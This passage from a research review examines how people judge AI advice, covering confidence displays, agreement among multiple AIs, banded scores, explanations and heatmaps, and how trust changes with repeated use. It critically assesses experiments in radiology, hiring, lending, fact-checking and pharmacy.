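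Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets better calibrated, and the cadets' response would make sense in the field, where testing usually improves a system. But the researchers set the correctness of the advice at random, so well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. The descriptions therefore couldn't help anyone tell right advice from wrong.

Cadets did resist wrong advice better than the public. In the easier rounds, they accepted about 8% of wrong AI recommendations, compared with about 18% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. But the cadets had got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the public 52%, which is close to guessing. Five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of the cadets' greater skill.

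Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure looks far too high. For the public, it is based on 1,592 trials, which is close to the expected number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people doing five easy rounds each, with advice in 45% of them, gives about 1,580). The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

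AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of radiologists that looked at confidence in individual outputs. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published the study in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right on 76% of cases, while the older GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right on 27%.

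Readers handled suggestions better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when the readers had more expertise (2.06). The link with model confidence was weaker among experts. Expertise also roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, and readers who were more confident in their own answers were somewhat less likely to accept one.

The first of these results doesn't establish that readers used the model's confidence to decide what to accept. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its confident suggestions and 50% of its unconfident ones, and a reader accepts everything. She will be right 90% of the time when the model is confident and 50% of the time when it isn't, an odds ratio of 9, even though she treated every suggestion the same. The finding on expertise is more useful here because it holds when the wrong suggestions are considered separately.

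### Agreement among several AIs

Reviewers can also judge how far to trust an output by whether other AIs agree with it. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, all three are right on 34.3% of yes-or-no questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single AI. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking panel applied the same principle to one AI by counting how many of its fifty runs agreed.

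Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs, each exactly 70% accurate. Each participant predicted either incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. The table covers cases from the three-AI groups in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
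|---|---|---|
| Income: accepted a right majority | 90% | 46% |
| Income: resisted a wrong majority | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending: accepted a right majority | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending: resisted a wrong majority | 42% | 75% |
| Dating: accepted a right majority | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: resisted a wrong majority | 32% | 65% |

People were much more likely to follow the AIs when they all agreed, which helped when the AIs were right and hurt when they were wrong. Overall, people were somewhat more accurate with three AIs than with one for income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating (about 68% compared with 64%), with no clear difference for reoffending. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further, and their advice did not help when they split three to two.

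Part of the problem is that the AIs were decision trees (sets of yes-or-no rules) that had learned from the same 500 cases. They probably made some of the same mistakes, so their agreement deserved less weight than the 93% calculation suggests. The same concern applies to three products built on the same language model. A reviewer who saw those products agree could be misled as badly as one who saw an inflated confidence figure.

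Tsuchiya and Baba argue that agreement also creates social pressure. Some participants wrote that they felt obliged to go along with the majority, and among those who had five AIs for the reoffending task, people who reported more pressure switched more often. But most participants seem to have treated agreement mainly as evidence. The first experiment found no link between pressure and switching in its other groups, and average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not make another 88 people follow them more on average.

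### Percentages or bands

A developer with a good confidence score still has to decide how precisely to show it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue that reviewers who weigh a score badly can make better decisions if they see a less precise version of it. Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but she gives the AI's score too little weight. When an application looks weak to her and the AI scores it 60, she refuses it, even though the score would justify approval if she weighed it properly.

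If the screen shows only "above 50", the score could be anything from 50 to 100. On average, that is stronger evidence than a 60, so a reviewer who would not have approved an application scored 60 may now approve it. But she may also turn down an application scored 95 that she would have approved had she seen the exact score. Whether she does better overall depends on how many applications of each kind she sees.

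Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the reviewer's own impression of each case, a single well-chosen cut-off would always beat the full score for someone who weighs evidence wrongly. Designers rarely know this, so they need one cut-off for everyone. The recommended choice is the score at which a person who knew nothing else would change from refusing to approving. If a repaid loan earns G and a bad loan loses L, the same break-even arithmetic as for showing an output puts this cut-off at

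L / (G + L)

The cut-off is 50% when the stakes are equal, and 80% when a bad loan loses four times what a good one earns. A cut-off set this way is close to the best one if small changes to it would not affect who follows the message, and if the people who follow it are typical of reviewers in general.

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 past applications, ten with each of five displays, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. Both kinds of mistake cost them the same amount, so the best cut-off in theory was 50.

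| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| "Above 30" or "below 30" | 69% |
| "Above 50" or "below 50" | 74% |
| "Above 70" or "below 70" | 67% |

Specialists were four points more accurate with the 50 cut-off than with the full score, or about three points after adjusting for differences between the applications. They also decided about three seconds faster. The other two cut-offs had no clear benefit over working without the AI, so simplifying a score does not help by itself.

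This is weak evidence that bands help people spot an AI's mistakes. "Above 50" is effectively a verdict to approve, and the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so any display that made them follow it more would have improved their results. Fact-checkers did have information of their own, and their accuracy barely changed when Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced exact scores with three averages.

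Offered a choice at the end, 69 specialists wanted to see the full score, 45 wanted to see only whether it was above or below a cut-off, and 35 wanted no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that basing each specialist's cut-off on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points, but they had not yet tested this.

### The reviewer's own chance of being right

A reviewer who wants to use an AI's confidence well has to compare it with her own chance of being right, which she may misjudge. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that people whose confidence did not match their correctness made more mistakes about when to rely on the AI, whether or not the AI's confidence was accurate. Showing the AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

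Ma and colleagues tried to estimate how accurate a person is likely to be on each prediction. Their system first watches the person make a few income predictions and works out rules that would produce the same answers. The person corrects any rules that don't match how they think. For each new profile, the system applies the rules to similar past profiles with known incomes. Its estimate of the person's accuracy is the share of those profiles that the rules get right, with closer matches counting more.

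The researchers then compared five arrangements with 289 people and an AI that was right 70% of the time.

| Arrangement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI recommendation with its confidence | 72.0% |
| The same, with the person's estimated accuracy beside it | 75.8% |
| Person answers first when they are more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden when the person is more likely to be right | 75.4% |

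Showing only the AI's confidence made people agree with it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve. The other three arrangements reduced agreement with wrong recommendations. Only the arrangement that changed the order made people significantly more accurate overall than showing confidence alone, though the other two narrowly missed statistical significance.

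The second estimate was most useful when the AI was wrong but more than 70% confident. On those profiles, people who saw both estimates were more accurate than people who saw only the AI's. One participant said that when the AI disagreed with her, seeing a higher figure for herself confirmed her opinion.

Of the 59 people who saw both figures, 15 ignored them and 14 doubted that the system could judge their ability, while five became less confident when their own figure was low. The method also requires past cases with known answers, and a reviewer's rules may change as she gains experience. A team that already audits a sample of its work could start with a cruder method and show each reviewer how often she has been right on that type of item.

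## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors, or make errors persuasive?

A low confidence figure gives a reviewer a reason to doubt an output but doesn't help them find the error. An explanation might help with that. When an AI confuses two dates for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, as in the earlier example, its reasons can show a fact-checker the mistake.

An explanation can also make a wrong label more convincing. If the AI's explanation is only that "historical records place the opening several years later", the fact-checker reads a fluent sentence with no visible flaw, and may feel that she has checked the claim when she has only read an argument about it. The experiments described earlier suggest that this happens, because an AI's explanations misled fact-checkers more than web or Wikipedia passages did. Other studies have found that explanations help.

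### When checking is cheaper than copying

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a theory that can account for both results. They argue that people who copy a wrong output have often weighed the effort of checking against the risk of copying, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough.

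In a simplified version of the argument, v is what a correct answer is worth to the reviewer, q is how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong, and c is the cost of checking, in the same units as v. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth doing when

c < q × v

Suppose a reviewer earns 10 cents for a correct answer and thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Checking is then worth up to 2 cents of effort. If it takes 5 cents of effort without an explanation and 1 cent with one, she will check only when she has the explanation. The explanation makes no difference if the task is so easy that checking takes 1 cent of effort without it, or if reading the explanation takes 4 cents of effort.

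By the same formula, if the explanation convinces her that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth half a cent, and she will skip even the 1-cent check. An explanation can therefore increase checking by lowering its cost, c, or reduce it by lowering her estimate of how often the AI is wrong, q.

Vasconcelos and colleagues studied effort and tried to keep trust constant by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", giving no accuracy figure and withholding people's results during the main task. Over five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

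The first experiment, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without highlighting, people copied wrong suggestions more often in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting made no clear difference in the small or medium mazes, but it reduced copying in the largest ones, where finding the route without help took the most work. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes. Their theory predicts the direction of the effect, but not how hard a task must be before an explanation helps.

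In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. People can follow a highlighted route at a glance, but they have to trace written directions such as "left, up, right, up" square by square. They also copied fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, as the formula predicts.

The mazes were very favourable to explanations because every wrong suggestion came with one that revealed the mistake. Explanations from real systems often don't reveal mistakes. An AI that mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour will probably highlight the shadow, and the highlight will look consistent with the diagnosis. The experiments show that people will use an explanation that makes errors easy to spot, but they don't measure how often AI systems produce one.

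### Reasons for rejecting an idea

Reviewers screening new ideas have fewer chances to spot a clear error in an AI's explanation. In a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 health projects should advance to the next round. They made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and written reasons.

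Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' conclusions about explanations have become less favourable as they revised their paper. An early version, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, concentrates on how often people followed the AI. Screeners followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without when the criteria depended on opinion, but the reasons made no significant difference when the criteria depended on facts.

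The 2025 conference version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, also examines decision quality. Screeners with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it, and the written reasons brought no further improvement. The paper warns only that reasons "may" lead people to reject more unconventional projects with high potential.

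Wrongly rejected ideas are a main finding of the 2026 version. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's article, the researchers compared screeners' decisions with those of four experts. Recommendations without reasons brought screeners' decisions closer to the experts', but adding reasons removed that improvement. Screeners who saw reasons advanced fewer projects that the experts would have rejected, but rejected more that the experts would have advanced. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the study as calling the increase in wrong rejections substantial.

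Okoone reports that people agreed with about 75% of the AI's recommendations whether or not they saw reasons. Among people who saw no recommendations, 54% of decisions matched the AI's. So the reasons probably changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. A written case against a project seems to have been especially persuasive.

At this stage, a wrong rejection is usually worse than a wrong pass, because later reviewers can still turn down a weak project but never see a good one that the first screener has rejected. The balance would be different in fraud detection, where an organisation may prefer reviewers to be suspicious. "Wrong" here means contrary to the view of four experts, since nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

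The early version offers a hint that checking helps screeners catch the AI's errors. When the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more while considering the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen the AI's reasons. They may have found mistakes by looking more closely, but screeners who already doubted a recommendation would also have had more reason to click around, so the pattern doesn't establish that checking changed their minds.

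### Information the AI does not have

An explanation can also lead a reviewer to neglect something that only she knows. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then predicted whether each of 40 new candidates should be hired, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

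For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers had made the most important of the three. Participants knew that the AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating. They answered once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short version of the AI's reasoning, and a third also saw a long version.

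| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied less on the AI once they had a personality rating that it lacked, but the groups that saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less accuracy from the extra rating. The reasoning covered only the other two ratings, so these groups had to work out for themselves how a candidate's personality should change the answer. Seeing an argument that looked complete seems to have made them less inclined to do so.

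The loss is smaller than it looks in the last row. Chen and colleagues report that showing the reasoning slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when people had no information of their own to add. People who saw the reasoning therefore started with higher accuracy, which accounts for some of their smaller gain. The increase in agreement, about four points, is more direct evidence of persuasion.

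Neither having people answer first nor shortening the reasoning prevented this. The short and long versions had about the same effect. Chen and colleagues had thought that a model's reasoning might help people judge its accuracy, because it often contains doubts and second thoughts. But they edited the reasoning before showing it. The long version contained three lines of argument for the same recommendation, and the short version kept only the first. Reasoning that went back and forth between two answers might have made people more cautious.

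### True reasons for wrong predictions

In some tasks, every statement in an explanation can be true and the prediction still wrong. For example, an AI might predict that a student will pass her course because she studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class and wants to go to university. These facts make passing likely, but if she fails, a reviewer who rereads the explanation will find no mistake in it.

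*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 320 participants. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers had instructed the model to give its prediction before its explanation, so the explanation justified an answer it had already given.

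None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase was of borderline significance with mildly persuasive explanations, and it seemed to shrink with extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Neutral explanations were evidently persuasive enough, and the exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

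The researchers then separated right predictions from wrong ones, in an analysis they had not planned. Much of the extra reliance came from wrong predictions. This is what unchanged accuracy would lead us to expect. By the break-even arithmetic used earlier, if the AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations make people follow right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, accuracy rises by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

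Accuracy stays the same only if people's reliance increases more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. But only 80 people saw each kind of display, so the experiment could easily have missed a two-point gain in accuracy. The results therefore don't rule out that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong predictions about equally.

Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice when explanations were misleading them. But they had only 20 cases and no independent way to check the predictions.

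### Heatmaps on mammograms

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI.

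AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers created errors by moving the AI's recommendation one step up or down for 30% of the mammograms. The recommendations used a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists did not know that any recommendations had been changed. On half of these readings, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding. On the other half, they decided first, and the researchers counted how often they changed a correct decision to match the wrong recommendation.

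| Followed the wrong recommendation | AI shown first | AI shown after a first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| With heatmaps | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps appear to have halved the share of wrong AI recommendations that radiologists followed, to 17% or 18%, whether or not the radiologists judged first. The adjusted odds ratios, 0.56 when the AI came first and 0.61 when it came second, suggest a smaller effect. Applied to the rates without heatmaps, they imply that radiologists would still have followed about 24% of the wrong recommendations in both arrangements.

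The fixed order of the sessions could explain some or all of the drop. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same 200 mammograms twice. By then they had more practice with the cases and with the AI, and may have learned to expect mistakes from it. The sessions, held between March and June 2024, were at least a month apart, which makes individual images harder to remember but doesn't remove the effect of practice.

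Accuracy on the unaltered mammograms rose from 86.2% in the first session to 90.1% in the last, so it's unlikely that the radiologists had simply started rejecting everything the AI recommended. But either practice or useful heatmaps would produce such a rise. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third.

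The way the researchers made the errors may also have favoured heatmaps. They changed the recommendation, but the AI had analysed the original image. If the heatmaps reflected that analysis, they would have contained information about the correct answer, and a radiologist could have seen a strongly coloured area beside a reassuring grade, or very little colour beside a worrying one. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to match.

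This experiment therefore offers promising but weak evidence that heatmaps help radiologists catch an AI's natural errors. It also can't show how often radiologists would follow wrong advice in ordinary screening, because half the mammograms showed cancer and the AI's error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept.

### The same kind of explanation in two tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares tasks more directly. In the small experiment mentioned earlier, people solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Seeing an explanation after the AI's answer raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve their accuracy (49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after).

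*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a second experiment, in which 100 people solved similar puzzles with different kinds of AI support. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People scored 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no kind of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a written explanation from a language model and 37.5% when they saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, but the differences between displays narrowly missed statistical significance.

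The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The questions ask what follows from a short passage, and the AI was again right on 60% of them. The table shows results for 80 people, 20 with each display.

| Display | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
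| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations led people to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Explanations that only increased trust could not have done both. The group that saw the language model's explanations was also the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

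One likely reason is that people could compare each step of a written argument with the passage in front of them. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, they would have had to match sentences about shapes and rotations to the picture, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. This fits the maze theory, though the experiments did not measure how much effort checking took.

The LSAT result needs repeating with more people and more questions. Each participant saw only four wrong answers from the AI, so a few explanations with obvious flaws could have made a large difference. People who saw the model's explanations still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes, and because the study had no group without AI, we can't tell whether they did better on those four questions than they would have alone.

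### Which explanations a reviewer can use

The helpful and harmful explanations differed most clearly in whether the reviewer could check them against something in front of her. A route through a wall is visibly wrong, and a bad inference from a short passage can be nearly as obvious. The hiring managers could check the AI's reasoning about education and experience, but this did not tell them how much weight to give personality. The people predicting students' results had nothing to check, because the facts in the explanation were true and the outcome was unknown. The MIT Solve screeners followed reasons more readily on matters of opinion, where even a reason that sounds weak is hard to prove wrong.

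The form of an explanation matters less than whether the reviewer can use it to check the AI's answer. Marks on the item are often quicker to check than paragraphs, and they helped in the mazes and perhaps on the mammograms. But heatmaps didn't significantly help in the visual puzzles, where a coloured patch doesn't show which rule the AI applied. Written explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy for students' results and incomes, yet worked best on the LSAT. Replacing text with a heatmap may just give the reviewer something else she can't verify.

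Expertise should help reviewers who can use it to test the explanation. In the mammogram experiment, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations they saw first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. With heatmaps, these rates fell to 20.0% and about 17%. The gap without heatmaps is seven readings out of 60, so it is weak evidence about experience in general. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier study that also found more benefit for people with less training. Internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays significantly better with the AI's annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly.

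Experts had no such advantage in the early MIT Solve results, where written reasons influenced them about as much as other screeners. Knowing the field may not help someone refute an opinion about how promising a project is. Reviewers can also judge the evidence correctly and still let a wrong AI output change their decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee doctors who saw wrong AI estimates while assessing breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they graded the image correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. The trainees saw risk estimates, not explanations, so the study doesn't test whether explanations have the same effect.

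Time pressure should make explanations more dangerous, because it makes checking harder while copying stays as easy as before. None of these experiments tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from the maze experiment on pay, where people copied fewer mistakes when they were paid more for accuracy. The LSAT volunteers had ten questions to answer, so they had time to follow an argument line by line. A reviewer with hundreds of items to finish in a day may stop reading the same explanation once they find a reason to agree with it.

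## How effort, trust and skill change with repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far took place in one sitting, with ten to a few hundred items per person. But a radiologist or fact-checker may see the same system's outputs every working day for years. Over that time she may check them less, come to trust the system more or less, or lose some of her ability to work without it. Any of these changes could undo an effect that researchers measured in a single sitting.

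### Why a better AI may get less scrutiny

Fact-checkers in a study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky spent less time on statements when the AI's confidence was high. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) modeled why a sensible person would do this and how it could make decisions worse.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good or bad. The AI gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, and its precision is a number a. When a is 1, the signal is random. As a rises, good candidates' signals cluster near 1 and bad candidates' signals near 0. If p is the share of good candidates overall, the chance that a candidate with signal s is good is

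P = p × s^(a−1) / [p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can accept the AI's answer without effort or investigate with effort C, which always reveals the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 on the same scale as C, she should investigate only when P is between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, her risk of a mistake without investigating is smaller than C.

Suppose half the candidates are good and investigating costs 0.1. The formula then gives these results:

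| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates investigated | Accuracy of recruiter and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% lowers the pair's accuracy by 0.6 points, because the recruiter investigates about half as many candidates. Few employers would choose the worse AI for such a small gain, since the better one saves so much work. The model also assumes that anyone who investigates gets the right answer, which makes a useless AI look ideal. Dell'Acqua uses the same assumption to prove that distrusting the AI never lowers accuracy. In practice it can, as it did for Almog's annotators, who often kept their own wrong answers when a more accurate AI disagreed.

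To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and paid them their usual rates plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter screened 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths. The recruiters screened four applications alone and eight with an AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was.

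| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, counting confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

(The figures for the three AI groups take account of differences between recruiters, and leave out 19 people who failed an attention check.)

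Dell'Acqua concludes that the 85% AI made recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel", but the evidence is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance. Only the score that counts confidence favours the weaker AI, and that result is borderline. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so they don't seem to have reduced their effort. The 75% group differed from both, taking ten seconds longer.

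Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have been right about ten percentage points more often if they had copied it every time. Inattention may have led them to miss some of the AI's errors, but they must have lost more accuracy by overruling it when it was right.

The extra attention that came with the weaker AI had started to fade within the hour. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer than those without AI over the first 16 of the 32 applications, and 7.8 seconds longer over the last 16. Their accuracy held up, so they may have become more efficient, but I would not count on a mediocre AI to keep reviewers alert for months.

 

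### Trust as a running estimate

Reviewers who use a system repeatedly also form a view of how good it is. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people tried to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. AI advice improved detection, and people did equally well whether they saw the advice immediately or after an initial evaluation. A computational model linked their willingness to agree with the advice to a level of trust that kept changing with their expectations of the AI.

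*Trusting Wisely*, a study of how children learn whether a partner is trustworthy, describes a standard rule for this kind of learning. After each experience, people change their expectation by a fixed fraction of the gap between what they expected and what happened. For an AI's advice, the rule would be

new trust = old trust + λ × (outcome − old trust)

After each piece of advice, the reviewer's trust moves a fraction λ (the learning rate) of the way toward the outcome, which is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a reviewer expects the AI to be right 80% of the time. Her trust rises to 82% after right advice and falls to 72% after wrong advice. A colleague who expected 95% would fall further after the same mistake, to about 86%. With enough feedback, both would end up close to the AI's true accuracy.

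Trust in an AI seems to react more strongly to its errors than to its correct outputs. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 American pharmacists to check whether the pills in a bottle matched a prescription. The pharmacists did 100 checks with each of two AI displays, learned each time whether the AI had been right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Their ratings changed by about 3 points after a correct output and about 16 after an error.

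The simple rule explains part of that difference. At a trust level of 0.7, an error leaves a gap of 0.7 and a correct output a gap of only 0.3. If errors also have twice the learning rate, trust settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

settled trust = accuracy / [accuracy + 2 × (1 − accuracy)]

The pill-recognition system is normally right 98.5% of the time, but Kim and colleagues used a larger share of the images it gets wrong, which lowered its accuracy in the experiment to about 79%. By this formula, trust would settle at 65% in the experiment and at 97% in ordinary use. Experiments with many added errors may therefore make people look much more distrustful than they would be at work. Kim and colleagues point out that errors might be more striking when they are rare, which would reduce trust in ordinary use and narrow this gap.

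The pharmacists' reactions weakened with experience, and each further error moved their trust ratings by about 0.4 points less than the one before. They reacted most strongly when the AI interrupted them to dispute a correct decision. When the AI wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell by about 18 points if its output appeared only when it disagreed, and by about 16 if the output was on screen from the start. The ratings don't measure whether pharmacists then followed its advice less.

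### Early errors, late errors and feedback

If people learn most from their first few experiences, a bad start should make them suspicious. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Of the remaining seven, four were wrong and three were correct.

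The first three suggestions did not meaningfully change how people handled the other seven. The learning rule may explain this, because participants apparently received no feedback, so anyone who had missed the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have already held firm beliefs about AI, or judged each suggestion separately.

The researchers also required half the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

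People who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate. This is weak grounds for hiring only sceptics, because four of the seven AI suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%, and accepting every one would have scored 43%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, accepting everything would score far higher than rejecting everything.

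Late errors can affect trust ratings more than earlier ones. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with an AI's classifications. Most participants saw one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or in between. Their final trust depended on the error's timing and seriousness as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a developer could manipulate trust by making sure a session ends well.

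Some of this would happen even if people learned sensibly. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error on the last of 14 images leaves trust 0.1 lower than a correct output would have. After an error on the first image, the 13 correct outputs that follow shrink the difference to about 0.025. A questionnaire at the end of a shift may therefore reflect the last few outputs more than the system as a whole. The pattern isn't universal. Freel and colleagues cite a robot study in which severe early errors damaged trust more than late ones.

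Trust also depends on which cases people see. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, trust fell over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. Participants rated wrong recommendations lower even before they learned which ones were wrong, so they could detect some errors without feedback.

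*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback helps reviewers learn when to follow an AI, in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely 12 couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then revised their estimates after seeing the AI's. Some learned the true outcome after each revision, and some saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

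Feedback raised the weight people gave to the AI's advice more reliably than explanations did, but neither improved accuracy much. With feedback, some people moved past the AI's estimate and others moved away from it. If someone's first estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, a final estimate of 70% would give a weight of advice of 1.5, and a final estimate of 30% would give a weight of −0.5. People often moved away from the AI's estimate after following it on an earlier couple and learning that their own first estimate had been better.

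Whether one couple goes on a second date is poor evidence about an AI's forecast. If the AI correctly gives a 70% chance, three in ten such couples will still decline. Even ten outcomes are too few to judge an AI by, since one that is right 70% of the time will often get only five or six right. Reviewers would probably learn more from a summary of several hundred past cases than from reacting to each result.

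In many jobs, nobody tells reviewers the true answer. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback judged a model by how often it agreed with them. A reviewer who does this will lose trust in the AI when it is right and she is wrong, and gain trust when both make the same mistake.

### Working without the AI again

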